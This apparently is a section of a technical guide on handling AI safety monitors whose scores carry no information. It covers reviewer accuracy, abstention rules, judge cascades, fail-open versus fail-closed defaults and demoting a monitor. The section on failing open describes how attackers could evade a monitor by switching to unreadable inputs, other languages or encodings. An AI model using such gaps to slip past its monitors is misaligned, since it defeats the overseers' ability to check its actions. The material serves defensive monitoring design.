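Banks have worked with queues like this for decades. Their software flags transactions that might be money laundering, and investigators dismiss each alert or report it to the authorities. A paper published by Swift, the interbank messaging network, estimates that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false and 2% to 10% lead to a report, but says such data are hard to collect. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) puts the share of false alerts at 95% to 98%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says it can exceed 98%. Banks often call this share the false-positive rate, although that term normally means the share of harmless transactions that are flagged. If 96% of a bank's alerts are false, its precision is 4%, about the same as that of the monitor in the running example.

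A "false" alert in these figures is generally one that an investigator dismissed. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out that banks receive little feedback on the reports they file, and the Swift paper says that less than 10% of reports are of immediate use to the police. The figures are therefore a better measure of investigators' workload than of how many alerts involve crime.

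*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* tested a second model that scores only the alerts a bank's rules have already raised. On real bank data, the model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones. At the same rates, the running example's queue would shrink from 2,090 flags to about 480, including 81 correct ones. Reading them all would take 24 hours instead of 105. The model learns from past alerts, so it may also learn the investigators' mistakes.

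*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that tried two ways of using such a score: putting the riskiest alerts first, and automatically closing the lowest-scoring alerts, which a dedicated team then checked. If the score carried no information, that team would find that the closed alerts were correct as often as the rest.

According to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), payment-fraud systems drop the alerts that specialists have no time to review, or sometimes send them to a backlog. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, tells them to consider transaction volume and whether staffing is adequate when they judge a monitoring system.

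### Queues with a deadline

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when alerts expire. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, lets a bank hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through, and the money usually can't be recovered.

The researchers compared several rules for sending transfers to analysts. One uses a fixed threshold and automatically blocks the transfers with the highest scores. Another, the adaptive rule, raises its threshold as the queue grows. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the adaptive one. With three analysts, the losses were 32% and 31% respectively, and 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread, compared with 12% of the adaptive rule's.

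The analysts' schedule mattered as much as their number. With six analysts, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when their hours were spread evenly over the day, but only 2% expired when the same hours followed the daily pattern of alerts.

The simulation also shows how a saturated score can overload a review queue. The researchers added noise to the fraud score, which pushed many transfers to the top of the scale. The score still had an AUROC of 0.87, but the adaptive rule had reached its highest permitted threshold, 0.999, so it couldn't shorten the queue any further. About 99% of its alerts expired, and it stopped at most 0.5% of the victims' money before the transfers went through. A simpler rule that capped alerts per hour kept expiries to about 1%. Victims lost 55% of the money under that rule, compared with 75% under the adaptive rule and 78% with no checks.

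Automatic blocking failed in a different way, by refusing too many legitimate transfers. With the noisiest score, the fixed rule refused about 423,000 of them in 20 days, and the estimated harm from those refusals was about seven times the value of the fraud.

Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how fast and how accurate the analysts were, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The advantage of a cap is more likely to hold, because a cap doesn't require items to have different scores. A team whose scores carry no information can randomly select as many flags as it has time to read and immediately apply a default rule to the rest instead of letting them expire.

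### How accurate reviewers are

The table of 200 reviews assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) measured how accurate real reviewers were. Three professional fraud analysts judged past transactions from an online retailer. The transactions had mid-range fraud scores, and the retailer normally sends such cases to people for review. About 15% were fraudulent. Without seeing the scores, the analysts caught 48.6% of the fraud and wrongly declined 18.7% of the legitimate purchases.

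Reviewers with those rates would uphold 44 of the running example's 90 correct flags and 374 of its 2,000 false alarms. Reviewing every flag would cut the false alarms by about four fifths, but the share of harmful requests stopped would fall from 90% to 44%. Harm in a written request may be easier to recognise than fraud in a list of transaction details, so a safety team's reviewers could do much better. The team would have to measure their accuracy, because the number of flags reviewed doesn't show how many harmful requests they wrongly cleared.

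Having several people judge each item improves accuracy but takes more reviewer time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five or six ratings was right 80.6% of the time. A team with time for 200 readings could review only 40 flags if each flag got five readings.

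An AI rater in the same study was more accurate than the people, at 87.7%, and combining the two raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers kept the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 of 1,918 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

That gain depends on the confidence scores being informative. The AI's confidence was the share of 50 runs that agreed, and it was fairly well calibrated. If it had carried no information, the 280 sentences would have been in effect a random sample, on which people average 80.6% accuracy and the AI 87.7%. Sending them to people would then have lowered overall accuracy to about 86.7%. Human review makes the verdicts worse when reviewers are less accurate than the monitor and the score can't identify the cases where reviewers do better.

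### Simulated teams and the choice of reviewer

Research on "learning to defer" studies when a model should decide a case and when it should pass the case to a person. Few real datasets record many analysts' decisions on the same cases, so researchers often simulate the analysts. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates 50 analysts who check bank account applications, each with limited capacity and their own pattern of errors. It measures total loss, counting a missed fraud about nineteen times as much as a wrongly refused application.

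The model alone had a loss of 918. In one set of tests, the system automatically refused the riskiest 5% of applications, sent the next 20% to randomly chosen analysts and accepted the rest, which lowered the loss to 755. Raising the analysts' share to 50% brought no further benefit, with a loss of 759. The extra reviews covered applications with lower scores, where there was less fraud to find and more opportunity to refuse honest customers.

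The researchers also tried to predict which analyst would do best on each case. With a mixed team, this gave losses of 765 to 790, slightly worse than the 746 to 768 from random assignment. They suspect the training data contained too few frauds for good predictions.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that did better, reducing the cost of errors by 8.4% on average with teams of nine simulated analysts. The analysts' error rates were assumed, and these rates varied widely with the assumed costs of errors. Where misses cost the most, the analysts missed about 3% of the fraud among the alerts and wrongly refused 34% of the honest applicants. Where misses cost the least among scenarios with the same alert rate, the figures were 49% and 19%. A gain of 8.4% is useful to a large bank, but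 it is small compared with the difference between finding 9 harmful requests and finding 40. A safety team should therefore look for a better way to order the flags before it optimises who reads them.

### Whether a wrong score sways reviewers

In FiFAR, teams of simulated analysts who relied heavily on the model's score had losses about a tenth higher than standard teams with similar overall error rates. Their mistakes coincided with the model's, so their reviews corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. This was built into the simulation, but experiments with people also suggest that a confident, wrong score harms people's decisions.

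*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) gave people advice from an AI whose stated confidence was either accurate or too high. People followed 41% of the wrong advice when the stated confidence was too high, compared with 28% when it was accurate, and the advice improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 12. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, so a deployer can't rely on reviewers to report inflated scores.

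Showing people an AI's confidence can also make them too sceptical. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismissed AI judgements that were accusatory and confident. A flag is a kind of accusation, so a score of 0.99 might sometimes lead a reviewer to clear a harmful request.

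*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. This is a reason to give reviewers the full context of a request and the authority to disagree.

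Amarasinghe and colleagues even found that showing the score helped. Their analysts caught the same share of fraud with it (49.3%), declined fewer legitimate purchases (12% instead of 18.7%), and took 51 seconds per case instead of 79, partly because they referred fewer cases to senior colleagues. All three analysts worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Adding explanations of the score made the analysts more confident and slower, but no more accurate.

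An uninformative score can't offer the same benefit, because any time it saves comes from trusting a number unrelated to the answer. Reviewers can instead use evidence they can check. In the Gemini study, Jain and colleagues found that showing people the AI's labels, confidence and reasoning led them to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a team has to repeat the test periodically.

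### Attention when harm is rare

A reviewer who reads 100 of the running example's flags in a day will see about four harmful requests. Someone who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 95.7% of the time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams handle alerts, defines one sign of fatigue as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. The evidence it cites for such a fall is mainly analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports.

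Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, measured how seeing AI judges' findings affected a human reviewer at their company, which generates short video adverts for online shops. Staff check each scene for mistakes, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and normally see a list of problems the judges found. One reviewer checked the same 60 adverts twice, two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the judges' findings on screen and in 19% without them.

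Without the findings, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The last group didn't seem to have fewer faults, because with the findings on screen, the shares marked in the same three groups had been 61%, 50% and 59%. The analysis was exploratory and covers only one person, but the decline is what one would expect if attention fades when nothing prompts it.

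It is harder to say which of the two reviews was more accurate. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's flags. The adverts under review probably contained more faults than that set, so misplaced trust may not explain the whole gap. The reviewers also rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags, so they weren't accepting everything. Seeing the findings probably helped the reviewers find real faults, but also led them to accept some that weren't there.

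The same study shows why reviewers shouldn't check only what the monitor flags. In 60 of the 88 reviews that reported a problem with the script, the script judge had flagged nothing. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore ask reviewers every question about every advert, whether or not a judge has flagged it. A safety team can't do this for 98,010 passes a day, but it can mix a few passes into the review queue without marking them as passes.

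### Appeals in the European Union

The largest body of data on human checks of moderation decisions comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users contest what platforms do with their posts and accounts. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's count that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years, and that the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them (about 30%).

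Users can also take disputes to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers disputes about six social media platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. In the nearly 3,000 cases where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The figure was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up.

These percentages don't show how often moderation goes wrong, because people choose which decisions to contest. If every appeal reaches the right answer, then

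odds(wrong | contested) = odds(wrong) × share of wrong decisions contested / share of right decisions contested

A platform that reverses 30% of contested decisions may be getting 30% of all its decisions wrong, if people contest right and wrong decisions equally often. The error rate could also be only 1%, if people contest wrong decisions 42 times as often as right ones, or 50%, if they contest right decisions about 2.3 times as often as wrong ones.

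The Appeals Centre's cases are even more selective. Three groups that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the cases it reviewed, and it sided with them 68% of the time. The groups presumably picked posts they thought broke the rules. The results also depend heavily on the subject. The centre overturned 80% of decisions to leave up suspected scams, but only 31% of those to leave up suspected misinformation.

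Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of all decisions, contested or not. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation separately from their figures on disputes.

Appeals are still useful to a deployer because they reveal particular mistakes and can move a flag up the queue. Complaints about posts left up also alert reviewers to content that no monitor flagged. But these complaints, like user reports, depend on someone other than the author seeing the post, so they are little help with private conversations.

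### Conditions for using human review

Reviewers shouldn't see a score that has failed the tests for information. The interface can instead show them the passage that triggered the flag, the surrounding conversation and the relevant rule. It also shouldn't sort the queue by score, because reviewers may notice the order and assume that the first items are the worst.

The team needs to measure its reviewers by seeding the queue with known violations that look like ordinary flags. Ten seeds among 200 reviews a day take up 5% of capacity and give 100 results in ten days. If reviewers uphold 80 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Comparing results from the start and end of shifts would show whether attention fades, though detecting a moderate difference takes several hundred seeds. A second reviewer should also judge a random sample of ordinary flags without seeing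 the first decision, since seeds don't measure how often reviewers uphold false alarms.

Seeds shouldn't be too common. Ten a day already roughly double the number of harmful items in the queue, and reviewers who expect more harm may behave differently. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same fraud analysts, used a sample of transactions that was half fraudulent. Seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues found higher accuracy at the real fraud rate of 15%, and they suggest the unrealistic share of fraud in the earlier sample may be one reason for the difference.

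Someone also has to decide in advance what happens to flagged requests while they wait for review. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flags a day, 1,890 go unread. Letting those through releases about 81 harmful requests, and blocking them stops about 1,809 harmless ones. Blocking is better only if a miss is worse than about 22 false alarms, the same ratio as for any flag whose score carries no information.

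Pauses can be more disruptive for AI agents, because one task involves many steps. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a probe that warns when an agent is about to reveal a secret. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless steps, it caught 82% of one model's leaks. But stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most harmless runs. If each harmless step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 20-step run would have a 64% chance of at least one.

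A default rule can make most of the decisions. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions went in the user's favour automatically because the platform hadn't supplied the content. The log should therefore record who or what decided each item, because otherwise an item that nobody read looks the same as one that a reviewer approved. Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator records whether a rule, an analyst or the end of the holding period settled each transfer.

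## Letting the monitor abstain

A monitor abstains when it declines to give a verdict on an item, which leaves the item to another reviewer or a default rule. Deployers hope it will abstain on the items it would have got wrong. An uninformative score can't identify those items, but some rules that ignore the score can.

Coverage is the share of items on which the monitor gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. Write g = 1 if the monitor gives a verdict on an item and 0 if it abstains, and e = 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over n items,

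coverage = Σg / n

selective risk = Σ(g × e) / Σg

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and the deployer hopes it also lowers selective risk. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off.

### Chow's rule

The best rule for abstaining, if the probabilities are right, comes from C. K. Chow, who derived it in 1957 and analysed its trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Let m be the probability of the most likely class for an item. The machine should answer if m is at least 1 − t and abstain otherwise, where

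t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

and W_e, W_r and W_c are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct answer. If a correct answer costs nothing, a rejection 1 and an error 10, then t is 0.1, and the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. No other rule rejects fewer items at the same error rate. The price is that some of the rejected answers would have been right.

The penalty for abstaining has to be realistic. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) set this penalty to zero in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a study of systems that check scientific claims. In Chow's formula that makes t zero, so the machine should answer only when it is certain. They therefore control coverage separately.

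*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing whether each item's probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. A score that carries no information can't show even which side of the threshold an item is on. As with the cost rule for thresholds, the choice with the lowest expected cost (keeping the flag, overruling it or abstaining) is the same for all 2,090 flags, so the deployer should abstain on every flag or on none.

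Chow also showed how to estimate the error rate without labels, from the share of items rejected at each threshold. With no rejections, the estimate is the average of 1 − m. Relying on this estimate is dangerous when the scores carry no information. If half of the flags score 1.00 and half score 0.99, their estimated error rate is 0.5%, but the actual rate is 95.7%.

### Risk and coverage with an empty score

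Suppose the service automatically blocks a request when the monitor accepts its own flag, and sends the request to a person when the monitor abstains. The table shows the error rate among accepted flags for the informative, flat and inverted scores described earlier, with ties broken at random.

| Share of flags accepted | Informative | Flat | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
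| 50% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| 7% | 69.0% | 95.7% | 98.0% |

With the flat score, abstaining reduces the number of automatic blocks but not the share that are wrong. With the inverted score, abstaining raises that share, because the monitor abstains first on the flags that are more likely to be correct.

The deployer should draw the risk-coverage curve for flags alone, as with the correctness AUROC. If a monitor is more confident in every pass than in any flag, it can cut its selective risk over all verdicts from 2.0% to 0.01% by abstaining on the least confident 2.1%, but those are exactly its flags.

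The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) chooses a threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate on accepted answers stays within a limit the user sets. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to software that identifies molecules. The method uses labelled data to compute an upper bound on the error rate at each candidate threshold, allowing for the number of thresholds tried. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit. With the flat score and a limit of 20%, no threshold would qualify, and the monitor would abstain on every flag.

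### A biosecurity-question audit

Abstention works well when confidence is informative. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested the decision model Jev on 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. On WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions about hazardous biology, Jev was right 85.2% of the time. Setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest to 97.1%. On a similar set about cybersecurity, doing the same raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9%.

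The WMDP-Bio figures imply that about 67% of the answers set aside were right, so deferring those questions would improve the final answers only if whoever took them over got a larger share right.

A threshold that worked on one dataset didn't necessarily work on another. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.9, 3.9% were wrong on WMDP-Bio, 7.5% on the cybersecurity set and 38.1% on LitQA2, a set of questions about research papers. Only 21 LitQA2 answers reached that threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. Two other datasets had rates of 0% and 50%, but the 50% came from a handful of answers.

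The audit also found that the number Jev returns as its "confidence" is not the probability of its answer. For a question with n options and a top probability of p, it is approximately

(p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For a yes-or-no verdict, confidence is 2p − 1, where p is the probability assigned to the verdict, so a probability of 0.95 appears as a confidence of 0.90. A deployer who mistook confidence for probability would make the monitor abstain more often than intended.

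These questions test knowledge of dangerous subjects, so the results don't show how well a model would recognise a dangerous request. They do suggest a way to handle uncertain items with few extra model calls. Reordering the answer options changed Jev's answer to many of the cybersecurity questions, and averaging its probabilities over four orders raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Doing this only for the least confident 40% of questions gave 97% of that gain, with an average of 2.2 calls per question instead of 4.

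### A cascade of judges

A cascade accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sends the remaining cases to a stronger judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a cascade to decide which of two answers was better, with Jev as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second. They set a confidence threshold of 0.9 in advance and tested it on 1,610 pairs of answers.

| | Tested on 1,610 pairs | Live test on 570 pairs from new sources |
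|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 90.9% right | 76.1% right |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.5% right | 90.2% right |
| Cascade | 93.4% right | 90.2% right |
| Share sent to GPT-6 | 31.5% | 74.2% |
| Cost compared with GPT-6 alone | 41% | 75.5% |

In the first test, the pairs sent to GPT-6 included 85% of Jev's errors. If Jev's confidence scores had carried no information, using them to choose the pairs would have been no better than choosing the same number at random, and accuracy would have been about 91.4%. The cascade was more accurate than GPT-6 alone because the two judges made different mistakes. Changing the threshold can't remove errors that both judges make.

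The live test used stricter thresholds, 0.95 for one source and 0.99 for the other, which the researchers had chosen using 100 labelled pairs from each. For every candidate threshold, they recorded d for each pair: 1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. They then took the cheapest threshold that satisfied

mean(d) − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d. This allows a loss of two percentage points even on a pessimistic estimate. In simulations with about 100 labels, a rule that used only mean(d) lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials, against about 5% for this one.

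When the judges had to spot false statements in general replies without a source to check against, Jev agreed with human labels on 53.5% of the replies, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence predicted its own errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold would help the cascade. Passing the replies to a stronger judge would not help either, because GPT-5.4, the strongest judge tested on them, reached only 56.0%.

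### Abstaining without the score

A deployer whose scores are empty can still find groups of items on which the monitor does badly, and make it abstain on those.

| Abstain on | Needed for each item | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Weak content categories | A way to identify the topic | Seeds and harmless items for each category |
| Untested languages | Language detection | The same test items in each language |
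| Unreadable inputs | Checks on file type, length and errors | A list of what the monitor can read |
| Inputs unlike the validated data | Internal activations or another numerical representation | Stored representations of validated items |
| One type of verdict | The verdict | Current error rates for flags and passes |

Li and colleagues sorted their tasks by content category. They considered Jev a good candidate for choosing between ordinary chat replies, recommended local tests for summaries, and sent difficult maths and coding problems to a stronger judge.

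The same approach can separate a monitor's flags. Suppose cybersecurity questions make up a tenth of the running example's traffic but cause 1,200 of its 2,000 false alarms, and the catch rate is 90% everywhere. If the monitor abstains on that topic, 881 flags remain, 81 of them correct. Precision rises from 4.3% to 9.2%, although the score still carries no information within each topic. The deployer then needs another way to handle 10,010 cybersecurity requests a day, including 10 harmful ones. With 100 seeds for a category, a measured catch rate of 90% means the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

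A monitor validated only in English may miss harm in other languages or flag harmless text, so the deployer should test each language separately. Detecting the language is harder for short messages and for text that mixes languages. Encoded text needs its own rule, since a monitor that works well on English may be unable to rank base64 strings.

**Input type.** A text monitor can't judge a recording or an image, and a monitor that truncates long transcripts can't judge the text it cut. Coverage can also differ between products from the same company. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* page described default safety settings for all Azure OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

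The software has to record these cases as unjudged, not as safe. Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error object. Abdaljalil and colleagues' claim checker makes this distinction by labeling each part of a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "missing". It accepts a claim only if every essential part is supported, so missing evidence never counts as support. A monitor could similarly pass a conversation only after it has read every attachment.

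**Distance from validated data.** Jürgens and colleagues describe two ways to measure how unfamiliar an input is. One takes its average distance to the nearest training items in the model's internal representation. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the input's representation, μ the average for the training items and Σ their covariance, which adjusts for directions in which ordinary items vary a lot. A deployer could replace the training items with those used to validate the monitor, and set the limit so that, say, 1% of ordinary requests exceed it.

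A monitor can get familiar-looking inputs wrong, such as a harmful request that closely resembles a harmless one from the validation set, as in Schwarz's matched pairs. In the molecule study, the best signal for abstaining was uncertainty about which candidate molecule was correct, not distance. Before using this rule, a deployer should therefore check that the monitor makes more errors on distant items.

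The monitor can also act on one kind of verdict and abstain on the other, like the answer-only rule in the brain-MRI study. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) supports a milder version, arguing that a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off than Chow's rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

In the running example, accepting passes and abstaining on flags gives a selective risk of only 0.01% at 97.9% coverage, but the accepted passes still include 10 of the day's 100 harmful requests. The deployer should report the number of misses next to selective risk, and recheck both when the share of harmful traffic changes.

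### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets unjudged items through and fails closed if it blocks them. The better default depends on how many of the unjudged items are harmful. The table compares abstaining on all flags with abstaining on one input type that makes up 5% of harmless traffic. It shows the second option twice, first with that type's normal share of harmful requests and then after attackers have switched to it for all of their harmful requests.

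| Unjudged items | Harmful requests released if open | Harmless requests blocked if closed | Blocking is better if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 90 | 2,000 | 22 false alarms |
| Unreadable input type, normal mix | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 false alarms |
| The same type after attackers switch to it | 100 | 5,000 | 50 false alarms |

Letting through requests the monitor can't read may be reasonable, but attackers who discover this can use it to avoid the monitor. The deployer can't use the monitor to detect this, because it doesn't read those requests, so the deployer needs to audit a random sample of them. The same risk applies to any abstention rule that users can trigger on purpose, for example by switching languages or making a file too long.

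Failing closed is also easier to justify when the result is hard to undo. Nobody can reliably recall an email that an AI agent has sent. An operator can remove a chat reply after a late verdict, though the user may already have read it.

### Delay, reduced service or a weaker model

Delay is useful if a verdict will arrive soon. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guide describes two modes for filtering text while a model is still writing it. By default, the service holds back each chunk until the content filters have checked it. Microsoft recommends this mode when safety and compliance matter most, such as for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The asynchronous filter suits applications that need fast replies. It fails open until the check finishes, because users see the text as the model writes it, and the application may have to remove some of it afterwards.

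Waiting doesn't help if no available monitor or reviewer can judge the item, or if reviewers already have more than they can read. The service can then offer less instead of refusing outright. It might answer a question but withhold web access, or let a coding agent propose a change without running it. It could also ignore an unreadable attachment and answer only the text, as long as it tells the user.

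A weaker model can limit the harm when an attacker needs the stronger model's abilities. Suppose that switching models costs a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal, and prevents 80% of the harm from a harmful request. If a miss is as bad as c false alarms, the total costs for the 2,090 flags are:

- release: 90c
- block: 2,000
- weaker model: 200 + 18c

Using the weaker model has the lowest expected loss when c is between about 3 and 100. For the unreadable 5% of traffic with its normal mix, the range is 125 to 4,500. These calculations don't require an informative score, but the deployer has to test the 80% figure for each kind of harm, because a weaker model may be unable to find a new software vulnerability but still able to write an effective threatening letter.

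## Withdrawing or demoting the monitor

A monitor with uninformative scores is still worth using if its verdicts do more good than harm. The deployer can check this by comparing the monitor with two simple alternatives, blocking nothing and blocking everything. Let c be the number of wrongful blocks that are as bad as one missed harmful request. On the running example's traffic, the daily costs, measured in wrongful blocks, are:

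- block nothing: 100c
- block whatever the monitor flags: 10c + 2,000
- block everything: 100,000

Let c be the number of wrongful blocks that preventing one harm is worth. The monitor is better than blocking nothing if 90c is more than 2,000, which means c is above about 22. It is better than blocking everything if c is below 9,800. If c is between about 22 and 9,800, the deployer should keep the monitor even if every flag has the same score.

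### Net benefit

Medical statisticians make this comparison with decision-curve analysis, a method for judging whether a diagnostic test leads to better treatment decisions. Its central quantity is net benefit:

net benefit = right flags / n − (wrong flags / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of requests and p_t is the lowest probability of harm at which the deployer would want to block. Since p_t equals 1 / (1 + c), the last factor is 1/c. Multiplying by n gives the day's net benefit, measured in harmful requests. For the monitor, this is 90 − 2,000/c.

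| One miss is as bad as | Block nothing | Use the monitor | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongful blocks | 0 | −110 | −9,900 |
| 50 wrongful blocks | 0 | 50 | −1,900 |
| 1,000 wrongful blocks | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| 20,000 wrongful blocks | 0 | 89.9 | 95 |

At a ratio of 50, the monitor is worth as much as one that stops 50 harmful requests a day and never raises a false alarm.

By the same arithmetic, how much the deployer loses from an empty score depends on the ratio. In the earlier example of an informative score, the top group had 45 right flags and 100 wrong ones. At a ratio of 10, blocking only that group has a net benefit of 35, while blocking every flag has a net benefit of −110. A deployer with an empty score can't pick out such a group, so it has to stop blocking altogether. At a ratio of 50, the deployer would block every flag with either score, so the empty score makes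 no difference to automatic blocking.

The calculation should count only the harm that the monitor alone prevents. If the AI system would have refused 80% of the harmful requests that the monitor flags, the monitor prevents 18 harms a day instead of 90. If the monitor still blocks 2,000 harmless requests that the system would have answered, the break-even ratio rises from 22 to 111.

The ratio also falls as harmful traffic rises. It would be about 222 on a day with 10 harmful requests and 2.2 on a day with 1,000. A deployer who withdraws the monitor in a quiet month may therefore need it back during an attack.

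Measured precision is uncertain too. If reviewers label 465 flags and find that 20 are correct, the true precision is probably between 2.8% and 6.6%, which puts the break-even ratio between 14 and 35. If the deployer thinks a miss is as bad as 5 wrongful blocks, or as bad as 100, that estimate is precise enough to decide. If the deployer's figure is 25, which is inside that range, reviewers need to label more flags.

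### How much precision an intervention needs

Break-even precision depends on what happens after a flag. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* calculates break-even precision for monitors that check a model's reasoning as it solves maths problems. When such a monitor flags a step, software inserts a note giving that step a confidence of 10%. The note can prompt the model to repair a mistake, but it can also make the model abandon sound reasoning.

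Let G be the gain in correct final answers when the flagged step really is wrong, and L the loss when it is sound. Flagging helps on average if precision is above

L / (G + L)

The study measured both quantities for four small open models by comparing the 10% note with a note of 95%. These are the results when the prompt also told the model to recheck its work if its confidence was low:

| Model | Gain on wrong steps | Loss on sound steps | Break-even precision |
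|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35 points | 9 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 points | 6 points | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 points | 23 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11 points | 81.4% |

A monitor whose flags are right half the time would help Phi-4 and Qwen but harm Llama and Mistral. The Phi-4 figure is the least certain, because its loss on sound steps came from only 18 partial solutions and could be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that the monitor flags exactly the step with the first mistake, but a false alarm can interrupt the solution before that.

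For automatic blocking, G is c and L is 1, so the formula gives a break-even precision of 1 / (1 + c). A deployer who can't improve a monitor's precision can still make the monitor worth using by attaching a milder consequence to its flags.

### Steps short of removal

The deployer can reduce a monitor's role gradually. The table uses the earlier assumptions that 200 of the 2,090 flags concern weapons and that these flags are correct as often as the others.

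| Role of the monitor | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every flagged request | 90 | 2,000 |
| Blocks flagged weapons requests and logs other flags | 9 | 191 |
| Logs all flags | 0 | 0 |
| Logs all flags while a replacement blocks | Depends on the replacement | Depends on the replacement |
| Switched off | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing the monitor to severe categories can help even when its scores carry no information, because a miss does more harm in some categories than in others. If a missed weapons request is as bad as 200 wrongful blocks and any other miss is as bad as 10, blocking the weapons flags prevents about 1,530 units of harm a day, while blocking the other flags adds about 1,000. Restricting automatic blocks to weapons therefore nearly triples the monitor's total benefit, from about 540 to 1,530 units a day.

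Logging flagged requests without blocking them doesn't prevent harm at the time, but it preserves evidence. The requests now get an answer, so reviewers can see what the AI system did with them. The logs can also help an investigator trace other requests from an account that has caused harm. If an AI agent can delete files or send money, a log entry may come too late to prevent the damage, so the deployer should restrict those actions before it stops blocking requests.

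A deployer who has a replacement monitor can run it in the background on the same traffic before letting it make decisions. Reviewers then learn most from requests where the two monitors disagree, because when they agree, any error is shared by both. A random sample of the disagreements is enough to compare the two.

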